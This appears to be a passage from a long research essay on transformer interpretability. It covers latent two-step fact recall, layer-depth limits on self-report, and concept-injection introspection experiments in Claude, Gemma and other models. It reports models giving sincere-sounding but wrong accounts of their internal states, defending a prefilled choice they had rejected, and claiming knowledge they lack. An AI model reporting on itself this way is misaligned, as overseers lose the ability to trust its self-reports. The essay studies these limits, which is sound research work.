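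To test whether this early recall affects the final answer, they added noise to the name that the question starts from, recorded the disturbed activations, and inserted these one at a time into an otherwise normal run. In GPT-J, the weaker model, disturbing the low layers at the last few words did more damage than disturbing them at the starting name, and the effect grew with the number of steps. Disturbing the low layers at the last few words did much less damage in LLaMA 3 8B. So the shortcut seems to matter most when a model is bad at the task.

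They also explain back-patching differently. They think that inserting a vector from a high layer strengthens the early recall of the answer, rather than letting the low layers use a bridge that was resolved late. This is possible, but they don't test it. One test would be to take a vector from a run on "The performer of Your Song is", which should contain Elton John and nothing about a spouse, and insert it into a run on the question about "Imagine". If the model then named Elton John's husband, the low layers must have used the bridge.

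The measurements in the lowest layers also need some caution because, as Liu and colleagues point out, Patchscopes is noisy there and may produce a common name, such as that of a country, which happens to match the answer. When they removed the least relevant outputs, the inversion in LLaMA's four-step averages remained but was small. The answer appeared at layer 5.8 and the first bridge at 5.9 with one filter, and at 5.1 and 5.9 with another. GPT-J's unfiltered four-step averages had no such inversion, with the first bridge appearing at layer 5.4 and the answer at 9.5.

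The swaps in Claude models are stronger evidence, because they test what the model uses and don't depend on when an outsider can first decode something. The two findings are also compatible, since a model can recall a likely answer early, then compute the bridge anyway and rely on it. Balesni and colleagues mention an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found two-step circuits and shortcuts operating side by side. In such a model, only some answers depend on computing the bridge in time.

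### When the bridge has the wrong form

A bridge could also form early enough and still be of no use. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four already trained models on invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", so no model could have memorized the combined answer beforehand. The models learned the single facts perfectly and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. But when they had to answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" without writing out the steps, all four did no better than chance.

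If chance determined which layers stored each fact, the wrong order should have caused failures on only about half of these questions. But fine-tuning might put all new facts into the same few layers, in which case hardly any pair would be in the right order. So Balesni and colleagues trained layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, which didn't help. They also rewarded the model for making the bridge readable at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones, and its direct answers didn't improve.

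These two experiments rule out less than they seem to. Training the low layers on "Russ is married to Hay" changes their weights, but it doesn't guarantee that "Hay" has formed by layer 12. The low layers might add a signal that higher, unchanged layers turn into the name. The second method never produced an early bridge on new questions, so we don't know what the model would have done with one.

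The models did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. Attention can read facts in the prompt directly, so no MLP has to supply them. A model that saw both facts in one training document may simply learn that "Showing" tends to come after "Russ". For this reason, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out test questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*).

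Llama 3 8B could also combine an invented fact with a real one. It learned, for example, that "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and was asked who created her favourite language. Over 17 sets of facts, it answered correctly about 20% of the time without writing any steps. It knew only about 65% of the real facts, so it correctly answered roughly three in ten of the questions it could have got right. Because no document had connected Nadia with the creator of Scala, Balesni and colleagues conclude that the model must have performed both steps.

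Balesni and colleagues leave open why a model can combine a fact from pretraining with one learned in fine-tuning, but fails when both facts are invented. They consider whether models represent the two kinds of fact differently, but that wouldn't explain why the mixture works. They suspect the failures occur because the bridge has two roles. As the result of the first lookup, "Hay" needs a form that makes the model output "Hay". As the input to the second, it needs a form that lets a later layer look up Hay's birthplace. When a model learns the two facts separately, nothing in training forces these forms to match.

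Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) observed such a mismatch directly in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They trained small models from scratch on facts that lead from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$. They then asked a model about $a$, took the vector it computed, which should represent $b$, and put that vector in place of the token $b$ in a question about $b$. If the two forms of $b$ matched, the model should have answered $c$, but it failed completely on combinations it hadn't seen in training.

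To fix this, the researchers added training examples, called identity bridges, in which the model only had to repeat $b$. In the simplest setting, the models then answered nearly all unseen two-step questions correctly. Accuracy fell as the number of possible first relations grew from one to nine. When the researchers corrupted some of the identity bridges, accuracy closely followed the share left intact.

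To explain why repetition helps, Lin and colleagues used a one-layer model that simply adds up what each token contributes to the scores:

$$\text{scores}(X) = \sum_{x \in X} W_x$$

Here token $x$ contributes $W_x$, a row of scores with one number for each possible answer. Training on the identity example and the second fact gives the row for $b$ high scores for both $b$ and $c$. The first fact requires only that the row for $a$ have a high score for $b$. But the usual training method tends to find solutions in which rows share as much structure as possible, so the row for $a$ also gets a higher score for $c$. The relation tokens determine whether the answer should be a bridge or a final answer, and the row for $a$ selects the right $c$. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that this model answers the two-step questions correctly if training includes the identity examples and fails if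 it doesn't.

A one-layer model can't do two lookups in a row. This one succeeded because training had created a direct link from $a$ to $c$, even though no example contained both. Large pretrained models may form such links too. After Lin and colleagues fine-tuned some on single facts, the correct city became more probable in response to prompts that left out the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of". This weakens the conclusion from the Scala experiment, because training could have linked Nadia to the creator of Scala without any document that mentions both. The model then wouldn't have needed Scala as an intermediate step.

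The identity-bridge work also partly supports the "too late" account. When Lin and colleagues started training with smaller weights, or kept the weights small during training, the vectors for "whatever $a$ leads to" became increasingly similar to the vectors for $b$ across the layers, and accuracy rose with this similarity. If a bridge forms late but resembles $b$, the following layers can presumably look it up, provided they store the fact.

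Timing and form probably matter to different degrees in different models. Lin and colleagues' small models couldn't use a transplanted bridge at all before they had seen identity examples, while low layers in Biran and colleagues' pretrained models could often use a vector from a higher layer. Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining may explain the difference, because it already teaches models to copy and restate words, which makes the two forms of a word match to some extent. A late bridge therefore plausibly causes many failures on real-world facts in pretrained models. For facts that a model picked up separately in fine-tuning, the lack of a suitable form seems more important. Better training could provide that form. It can also move facts to higher layers or store extra copies there, but it can't let a low layer use a bridge that forms above it.

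### Newer models without written steps

Most of these failure rates come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so it would be a mistake to apply them to current ones. Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the gap between direct answers and written reasoning shrinks as models grow, though they warn that larger models may also have memorized more of the answers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes the gap as persistent and notes that higher layers often don't use a bridge the model has retrieved correctly, but it cites studies from 2023 to 2025 for this.

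Recent models can do a great deal in a single pass, at least in arithmetic. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 frontier models on arithmetic problems and on the multiplication of four-digit numbers, without written working. GPT-5.5 came close to a perfect score on both tasks and got 98.5% of the multiplications right. (For models whose interface didn't let the researchers write the beginning of the answer, selection effects may have distorted the scores.)

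A person would need pen and paper for such a multiplication, but a transformer can compute many of the partial products side by side in the same layer and then add them up in a few rounds. The score therefore measures how much a model can compute before it answers, not how many dependent steps it can chain together. Linked facts are harder to look up in parallel, because a model that relies on the bridge can't look up Lennon's spouse before it has identified Lennon.

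So the older two-step failures don't reflect a fixed limit on what transformers can do. A model can complete more steps if it has more layers, stores extra copies of facts in higher layers, or represents bridges in a form that more layers can use. The swaps showed that newer Claude models do use bridges. The chain still has to finish by the last layer, and in Opus 4.5's calculation the third result arrived with almost no layers left.

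### Naming the intermediate result

To report which state it thought of when it answered "Austin", a model has to pick out Texas from everything else it has computed and turn it into the next word. This takes layers of its own, which must come after the layer where the representation of Texas forms, just like the layers that look up the capital.

Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour, have speculated that introspection in language models is a form of two-step reasoning, as Balesni and colleagues note. Suppose a model has to give the first letter of the answer it would give to some question. It has to compute the answer and then find its first letter. If the answer forms in a layer close to the top, there may be no suitable layers left for the second step. A probe could then find the answer easily, but the model still couldn't report anything about it in that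 pass.

A bridge might also have a form that suits the next lookup but that the model can't easily turn into a word. This seems to be less of a problem in Claude models, where the part of the bridge that the model can put into words also seems to affect the answer most. For 90 two-step questions, the J-lens researchers split the representation of each bridge into a part that the lens can express in words and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder.

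Depth still limits which layers can read an intermediate result. In the arithmetic example, the top 29% of layers can read 21 from the point where it ranks first, and about the top 21% can read 42. These shares stay the same at every later token. The result 49 has the fewest layers left above it, but the model outputs it, so every layer can read it at the next position. The hardest of the three to report is 42, because it forms late and never appears in the text.

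If the model named 42 when asked about its second step, it might have redone the calculation, since the whole problem is still in the prompt. To tell the difference, a researcher could replace 42 with another number during the original calculation, leave the later tokens alone, and then ask. A model that reads its earlier state should name the replacement, while one that recalculates should still say 42.

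## Which states can be reported at the token where they arise?

If Opus 4.5 named 42 in the same pass that computed it, nobody would need to wonder whether it had redone the calculation later. A same-token report begins with the token that this very pass produces. It is the most direct self-report a transformer can give, and a state has to meet three conditions to appear in one:

1. Remaining depth. Enough layers must lie above the state to register it and turn it into a word.
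2. Format. The state must have a form that those layers can read.
3. Output slot. The next token must be free to carry the report.

The first and third conditions come from the architecture, because the stack has a final layer and each pass produces only one token. The second comes mostly from training, which shapes how the model stores its states and which information its layers learn to use.

The table applies the conditions to six states, assuming the user has already asked about each state by the time it forms.

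| State | Enough layers left? | Readable form? | Next token free? | Same-token report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the text | Probably | Yes | Yes when answering, no when continuing the text | Yes |
| Familiarity of a name | Probably | Yes, at least for a "yes" or "no" | Only if nothing follows the name | Possible, but rare in a chat |
| Bridge entity ("Texas") | Depends on where it forms | Often | No, if the model is about to say "Austin" | Only in place of the answer |
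| Chosen next word | Enough to say it, few to comment on it | Yes | The word itself takes it | The word appears without comment |
| Final scores | No | No layer receives them | No | No |
| Token actually drawn | No | No layer in this pass receives it | No | No |

Same-token reports are rare in a chat for other states as well as names. A chat prompt ends with a marker that opens the model's turn, so any state that forms while the model reads the user's words forms at an earlier position, where the user has already supplied the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. The J-lens detected "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the activations while the model was still reading that sentence, but the model can't warn the user until its own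 turn begins. In a chat, a model can therefore report a state at the same token only if the state forms at the marker or while the model is writing.

No state is better placed to be output than the chosen next word, but that word takes up the only token available at that step. A model that outputs "Austin" can't use the same token to report that it had settled on Austin.

The final scores and the random draw that picks the token come after the last layer, so no layer in the pass can report them. If a user asks a model for the probability that its reply will begin with "seven", some middle layer may produce a forecast of that probability, which the model can then report.

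### How many layers does a report take?

Whether a model can report a state at the token where it arises depends on what the model has to do with the state. Naming it seems to take few layers. The J-lens researchers wrote sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country or a country that the sentence did *not* describe. They used 63 items on which the model normally did both correctly.

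Removing the lens vector for "France" between about 38% and 54% of the model's depth hardly affected its ability to name France. But when the model was told to avoid France, the same removal made it about five times as likely to say the word. Removing a different concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. Between 75% and 92% depth, removing "France" made the model less likely to say the word, whether it had been told to name France or avoid it.

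So a model can output a word from a late representation, but it needs the representation earlier to determine how to respond to it. Avoiding a word isn't a self-report, but it resembles answering "yes" to "Did you notice an unexpected thought?" because in both cases the model has to produce a token other than the name of the state. This also fits a failure Lindsey saw when he injected concepts into late layers, where the model sometimes output the word first and detected it only afterwards.

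Past roughly 92% of the model's depth, the J-lens mostly shows the word the model is about to output. A state that first forms there may still change that word, but the model has almost no layers left to answer a question about the state.

### A state can be present in the wrong form

To test which representations a model reports from, the J-lens researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. At the colon before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials. None of the new items had been in the top ten before the swap.

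By itself, this is weak evidence about format. The J-lens selects its vectors by their average effect on the model's output, so it would be surprising if swapping them didn't change that output.

The researchers therefore also built concept vectors without the lens. They prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the activation just before it replied, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. Then they split each vector much as they had split the bridge entities. They call the part that can be built from a small number of J-lens vectors (here 16) the J-space part. It typically contained only 6–7% of the variance.

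The researchers scaled both parts to the same strength and repeated the swaps. The J-space part put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, and the much larger remainder did so in 5%. Even that 5% seems to have depended on the J-space. The effect fell to zero when they held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept back into them.

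Some of the gap between 59% and 5% is built into the method, because the remainder excludes the directions that most promote the relevant words on average. The remainder could still have affected the answer by a route that matters only in this kind of prompt, but there is little sign that it did. A probe that finds a concept accurately may therefore be reading the 93%.

The experiment is weaker evidence about timing, because the swaps covered every token position and so don't establish that the model chose soccer at the colon. In a small test with seven prompts, the researchers asked a model to think of an item and not reveal it yet. The item it later named was typically at or near the top of the lens's ranking while the model was still reading the request. "Soccer" may likewise have formed before the colon, in which case naming it was partly a report of an earlier state.

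### Using information without reporting it

Two further experiments are less subject to the concern about circularity because they compare reporting information with using it in another way.

In the first experiment, the researchers used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. With a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" in all four tasks. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question. The model now called the language French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence in the middle of the passage.

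The model therefore uses one representation to report the language and another to write in it. If the two conflict, a sincere-sounding report can be wrong about the information steering the text. The Hugo answer is also relevant to the circularity worry, because a vector that merely made the model output "French" wouldn't lead it to name a French novelist.

The language-switch question complicates this a little, because the model still gave the correct verbal answer, "Yes, it switches," after it had lost the right language name. A yes-or-no answer may need only some signal that two parts of the passage don't match, and the model could have that signal in readable form even when it gets the name of the language wrong.

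In the second experiment, the model continued texts with fixed-width lines, which requires tracking how many characters a line contains. Across eleven passages, it broke lines at about the right place, yet the lens showed essentially no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line in one passage, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the model answered "F" without ever writing a number, and numbers appeared in the lens at even more positions.

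They then replaced every lens vector for a number in the forties with the vector for the corresponding number in the sixties. The answer "46" became "65" and "F" became "S", but the line break stayed where it was. The model had been using the length throughout, but put it into a reportable form only when the task required it.

A state may be reportable at the token where it arises only because someone asked about it beforehand. In a related test, the researchers placed one of two questions before the same passage. When the question asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When it asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" or a related word appeared at three positions in the passage. A question placed after the passage couldn't have affected those positions, so the model would have had to derive the part of speech at a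 later token.

The reportable form can also change while the underlying information stays the same. The researchers showed the model a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, barely moved. They ran versions of this test on four properties, with 24 examples each, and also found the reverse. A sentence that was actually in the past tense moved the tense probe by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down in the lens.

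Information can also be readable for one kind of question but not for another. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how a model keeps track of several people in a story. At the tokens about the second person, the model stores information about that person in one set of directions and a copy of the information about the first person in another, largely separate set. If Alice is tall and Bob comes next, a linear probe can find "tall" both at Alice's tokens and in the copy at Bob's. When someone asks whether anyone in the story is tall, the model uses only the version at Alice's tokens. It uses the copy, together with the set for the current person, for questions such as who came after Alice or whether two neighbouring characters have conflicting traits.

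None of this follows from the depth rule, because a higher layer receives the whole residual stream, including the 93%, the line length and the copied "tall". With different weights, it could read them.

### The next token usually has another job

Even when a state has the right form and enough layers remain to process it, it can't be reported at that token if the next token has to be something else. Lindsey asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured how closely the activations on the sentence's tokens matched the vector for that word. About two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1's layers, the match was strong on some tokens and weak on others, with no obvious pattern. When he told the model *not* to think about aquariums, the match was weaker but still slightly above zero.

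In the older Claude 3 models, the trace stayed above its baseline through the final layer, as if the model were about to output the word. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, it returned to baseline by the final layer. Lindsey calls the representation in the newer models "silent", but he also suggests that the trace may fade because more capable models are more confident about the next word of the sentence, and that word outweighs everything else in the last layers.

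The J-lens researchers found the same pattern with a different measurement. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", inside "crookedly", "orange" ranked first in the lens across a range of layers. In the final layers it was replaced by "edly", which is what the model wrote. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens at the same token showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The model had done both steps of the calculation in that forward pass, but its only output was "edly".

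A word that the model has planned but not yet written can affect the words it writes first. At the start of the line following "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme. Replacing "fight" with "light" also changed the word before the rhyme, so "coming fight" became "morning light".

It is less clear that models hold such concepts on purpose. Mentioning citrus fruits in the prompt made them appear in the lens almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on them, and telling it not to think about them made little difference. Only telling the model that the concept was irrelevant brought the rate well below that of a mere mention. This hardly matters for the output slot, because either way the concept was in the activations in a reportable form and the next token was already needed for the copying task.

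Some states also compete before the output stage. When the model had to hold two concepts in mind, both appeared in the lens at the same token about as often as expected by chance. A concept and a calculation usually appeared at different tokens. Where one was present, the other was present only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. The correct result also reached a high rank somewhere in the copied sentence less often, in 72% of trials instead of 95%. Similar competition may occur when a model has to do its task and monitor itself in the same pass, though nobody tested that here.

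A model may not report a state even when it could use the next token to do so. In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food costs. They then wrote the start of its reply so that it picked the option it had rejected. Right after "Option A" or "Option B", the lens showed a strong "BUT" in capitals. The model could have objected at the next token, but in 88% of cases it argued for the option it had been given, and in 11% it ended its turn. When the researchers instead made it state a factual error, or attributed an obviously wrong preference to someone else, it argued for the error only 3% of the time. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from what the model learned to say after such openings.

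### "I know this name"

When a user asks about a person, a model has to retrieve what it has learned about them, and it may also judge whether the name is known. Lindsey cites two studies that identified circuits involved in distinguishing known names from unknown ones: *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) and a case study he carried out with colleagues. In the case study, the mechanism for judging whether an entity is known appeared to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve information about it.

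This separation means that a model can report on one state when asked about another. For example, a chemist's name might occur in thousands of training documents, none of which mention where she studied. If a user asks whether the model knows which university she attended, the model may say yes because the name is familiar, then have to make up an answer when asked which one. The "yes" did depend on an internal state, the familiarity of the name, but the user had asked whether the model could retrieve the university. A model could also wrongly say no if it has learned one fact about an obscure person very well but still treats the name as unknown.

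Familiarity has an advantage over recall on all three conditions. If the judgement forms early, many later layers can use it. It only has to shift the answer towards "yes" or "no", so a simple format is enough, and one token can express it. The retrieved fact may arrive later and take several tokens to write out. A rough judgement can therefore determine how an answer begins before the better evidence is available.

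The lack of feedback can explain part of this. If the familiarity judgement forms below the layers that retrieve the fact, it is a forecast of whether the lookup will succeed. By the depth rule, a failed lookup higher up can't correct that forecast in the same pass.

But the depth rule doesn't force a model to answer from the early judgement. A layer above the lookup could check whether the lookup had produced anything and base the "yes" or "no" on that. A chat also usually has several tokens between the name and the start of the answer, and the layers above the lookup can read its result at each of them. If a model still says "yes" after a failed lookup, it probably learned to rely on familiarity because names that come up often in training tend to come with facts. People, whose brains have plenty of feedback, also sometimes feel sure they know an answer and then find they don't.

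An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could take a name that a model knows well, block the retrieval of one associated fact, leave the familiarity signal intact, and ask several tokens later whether the model knows that fact. A confident "yes" would mean that the layers above the lookup had access to the failure but didn't use it, so missing feedback couldn't be the reason for the wrong answer.

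Results from training suggest that missing feedback isn't the main cause of these mistakes. Lindsey cites Kadavath and colleagues, who found that developers can fine-tune a model to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. He also cites Cheng and colleagues, who built datasets around what a particular model could and couldn't answer correctly, and found that training on them helped the model recognise and admit gaps in its knowledge. Such training helps even though it changes only the weights and doesn't add any path from higher layers to lower ones.

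## At which layers can a model notice a state that was put there?

In concept injection, researchers choose the layer where a state enters the model, so they can vary how many layers lie above it. They can't easily do this with a model's sense that it knows a name, because training determines where that sense forms. Lindsey injected concepts at many layers of Claude models and measured how often the models noticed.

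### The injected-thoughts experiment

Lindsey started with 50 random words, among them "dust", "trumpets", "secrecy" and "amphitheaters". For each word he gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply, when the model was about to start talking about dust. He then subtracted the average activation for 100 other words, which removes whatever all these prompts have in common. If $h_c^{l}$ is the activation for concept $c$ after layer $l$, and $\bar{h}^{l}$ is the average, the concept vector is

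$$v_c^{l} = h_c^{l} - \bar{h}^{l}$$

He injected the concept by adding $\alpha v_c^{l}$ to the residual stream at layer $l$ during a new conversation. He tried injection strengths $\alpha$ of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

In the new conversation, the user claims to be an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. A prewritten "Ok." stands in for the model's reply. The user then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection covers every token from the line break just before this question through the end of the answer.

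Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the replies. To pass, a reply had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, and name the right concept or a closely related one. It also had to claim detection before it mentioned the concept, or at the same time. "I noticed an injected thought about dust" passes, but "Dust. The thought is about dust" fails. This rule enforces his internality criterion, since a model that has already written "dust" could infer the thought from its own text.

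Claude Opus 4.1 passed in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. That layer was about two thirds of the way up the model. In other Claude models, the success rate also tended to peak in the upper half, though not always as sharply. The production models (the versions Anthropic offers to customers) never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials where Lindsey injected nothing.

Twenty percent of 50 trials is only ten replies, and chance can easily shift such a count by three in either direction. Picking the best of many layers and strengths also slightly inflates the top score. The contrast with zero false alarms is still far too large to be luck, but the exact position of the peak is less certain.

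The strength of an injection matters as well as its depth. The model often didn't notice weak injections, and strong ones made it talk about the concept instead of answering the question. In one case between these extremes, Lindsey injected "ocean" and Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the vector influenced the text even though the model didn't report it.

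### When the word comes first

Injections in later layers sometimes produced a stranger reply. When the injected concept was "amphitheaters", the model first denied detecting a thought, then wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters". It stopped, remarked that this was odd, and correctly named amphitheaters as the injected thought.

The depth rule offers an explanation. If the injection enters near the top of the stack, the few layers above it may be enough to make the model output the word. But the model can answer "yes" only if a higher layer detects that the vector doesn't fit the conversation and that result then changes the answer from "no" to "yes". Later tokens don't add layers above the injection.

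The model could eventually notice because it had written the word. Once written, "amphitheaters" is fed into the first layer as text, and every layer can process it. The model then no longer needs access to its own activations to recognize that the word is out of place, so Lindsey's grading rule is right to count such a reply as a failure.

Another explanation is possible. Lindsey recorded his vectors just before the model began to respond, and in late layers the activations there probably represent the coming words more than the topic. A vector from a late layer may therefore do little more than make the model more likely to say "amphitheaters". The model could then say the word without any recognition, even if many layers remained.

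### Separating storage from noticing

Lindsey acknowledges that his curve depends both on where the model represents concepts and on how higher layers process them, because he injected each vector at the layer he had taken it from.

The number of layers above the injection point can't explain the whole curve. If it were all that mattered, injection would work best at the lowest layers, which have nearly the whole stack above them, but results there are poor. One possible reason is that the low layers haven't yet built a useful representation of "dust" at the token where Lindsey recorded it, so the vector he took from them contains little of the concept.

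The size of the vectors could also distort the curve. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, ran a version of the experiment on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They found that concept vectors in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41, so they scaled each injected vector to a fixed share of the length of the activation they added it to. At a share of 20%, the success rate was zero at layer 21, reached 16% by layer 29 and peaked at 38% at layer 37. Differences in size therefore don't explain the peak in this model. But the researchers also took each vector from the layer where they injected it, so the first problem remains.

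To separate the two causes, a researcher could take vectors from every layer and inject each of them at every other layer, at the same relative size. If a vector from the best layer, two thirds of the way up, also goes unnoticed when injected near the top, then late injections fail because there are too few usable layers above them. If the model notices it there, the problem was the vectors that Lindsey took from late layers. Layers don't all use the same coordinates, so the researcher would also have to check that a moved vector still represents its concept, perhaps by having the model complete the sentence "The thought is about".

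Another approach is to find the layers that do the noticing and see whether they stay the same when the injection moves.

### From the injection to "yes" or "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, took this approach with Gemma 3 27B, whose 62 layers they number from 0 to 61. They used Lindsey's method and his 50 concepts, and added 450 more. The model most often both detected and named a concept when they injected it at layer 37 with a strength of 4. With these settings it claimed to detect a thought in 38% of trials and gave no false alarms. (The zero holds for prompts that number the trial from 1 to 10. For some reason, the words "Trial 30" reliably make the model claim that it detects apples.)

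Detection rates varied widely between concepts. Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. It detected "garlic" in every trial and "silk" in none. It also missed abstract concepts such as "irony" and "karma", whereas Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns. All these injections had the same number of layers above them, so depth can't explain the differences.

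An injection at layer 37 is followed by 24 more layers. Macar and colleagues replaced the MLP's output in these layers, one layer at a time, with its average output in runs without an injection. The replacement had the largest effect at layer 45, where it cut detection from 39% to 24%. Layer 45 was also the only layer whose MLP output, copied from an injected run into a normal one, clearly raised the rate at which the model claimed to detect a thought.

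When they injected at layer 29 instead, layer 45 again had the largest effect. This partly separates storage from noticing, because the most important layer for noticing stayed the same when the injection layer changed. By the depth rule, an injection above layer 45 can't reach that layer's MLP at any token. Late injections should therefore be harder to notice in this model even if the vectors are good, and detection did peak when the injection was in the middle layers.

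To see what these layers compute, the researchers split the MLPs' activity into features, which are units that each respond to a fairly specific pattern. They traced this route from the injection to the answer:

1. When there is no injection, certain features in layers 45 to 61 push the answer towards "No". Macar and colleagues call them gates. The most important one, in layer 45, is also active in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "I can't say no".
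2. An injection at layer 37 activates a different set of features, which they call evidence carriers. Most of these lie in the layers just above the injection, especially layer 38. Each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to a subject, such as geology when the concept is "granite", and others to interjections and informal turns of phrase.
3. The evidence carriers suppress the gates.
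4. The push towards "No" weakens, and the model can answer that it detects a thought.

Interventions support the last two steps. When the researchers disabled the evidence carriers, the main gate became roughly twice as active. When they reset 200 gates to the levels they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' levels from injected runs into normal runs, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25% of trials, even though there was none. The 200 features that most directly promote "Yes" did not matter. The model seems to say "yes" mainly because the injection switches off its usual "no" response.

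The evidence carriers number in the hundreds of thousands, and no small group of them is essential. Resetting 441,000 of them reduced detection to about 14%, a smaller reduction than resetting 200 gates produced.

This circuit may also explain why, in Lindsey's experiments, subtracting a concept vector at strength 4 led Opus 4.1 to report a thought about as often as adding one did. In Gemma, the gates are most active when there is no injection, and become less active whether a concept vector is added or subtracted. If Opus 4.1 has a similar circuit, it would detect both kinds of interference. The words it named after a subtraction ("mirror", "water", "Pennsylvania") showed no pattern, which suggests that it detected a disturbance and made up the content.

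Such a circuit could fit in two or three layers, because the architecture only requires the evidence carriers to be above the injection and the gates to be above the carriers. In Gemma, training has spread the circuit over more than twenty layers. An injection can therefore come after much of the circuit, even when many layers remain.

### Noticing and naming

Macar and colleagues measured naming separately from detection. They started the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish. The later the layer at which they injected the concept, the better the model named it, whereas detection declined after the middle layers. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 58% to 46%, so most correct naming doesn't depend on the circuit that determines whether the model answers "yes" or "no".

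This matches the experiment on naming or avoiding France, in which a late representation could still produce its own name but no longer affected how the model used it. It also explains "amphitheaters" if Opus 4.1 resembles Gemma in this respect, because a late injection comes after much of the mechanism for noticing a thought but leaves enough layers to output the word.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) ran the test with 821 concepts on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected injections most often at layer 30 (54% of usable replies) but named the concept correctly most often at layer 70 (14%). In Llama, however, both rates were highest at the same layer, layer 30 (32% and 13%).

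They also used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at each layer in trials where the models wrongly answered "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and it fell again in the late layers. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, saw a similar pattern in a smaller Qwen model. Gates in Gemma's upper layers that promote "No" would produce this late drop. So when a model wrongly answers "no", the signal sometimes seems to have reached the upper layers but been outweighed by a stronger tendency to say "no".

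### What post-training contributes

Gemma can notice injections only after post-training, the further training that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant. The base model, which lacks this training, claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. Lindsey likewise found that none of the base Claude models he tested claimed to detect a thought more often with an injection than without one.

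Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers have published a copy from each training stage, to find out which part of post-training matters. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate good answers. After this stage, the model still claimed to detect an injected thought more often when there was none than when there was one. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. After DPO, false alarms fell to about zero and the model detected a moderate share of injections.

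The researchers then repeated this step with 5,000 random pairs from OLMo's data. Detection exceeded false alarms by 14 percentage points. When they trained on only the better answers, false alarms exceeded detection by about the same amount, and when they shuffled which answer counted as better, the difference was close to zero. The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Even with pairs only about mathematics, detection exceeded false alarms by 8 points.

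So the comparison between answers seems to matter, though none of this training was about injected thoughts. Macar and colleagues don't know why it has this effect. It also doesn't explain the whole advantage in Gemma. When they trained the base model with DPO themselves, the advantage was at most 5 points, compared with 38 for Google's finished version.

Post-training also suppresses some of the detection ability it creates. Models learn to refuse harmful requests, and one direction in the activations largely controls refusal. When the researchers removed that direction from Gemma, detection at strength 2 rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7%. They also trained a single vector, added it permanently at layer 29, and tested the model on concepts that weren't used in that training. Detection rose by 75 percentage points with no false alarms.

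These versions of Gemma all have the same 62 layers, and information travels between the layers in the same way. Many of the failures with an injection at layer 37 must therefore come from training, since the layers above it can do far better with a small change.

### Is two thirds a general rule?

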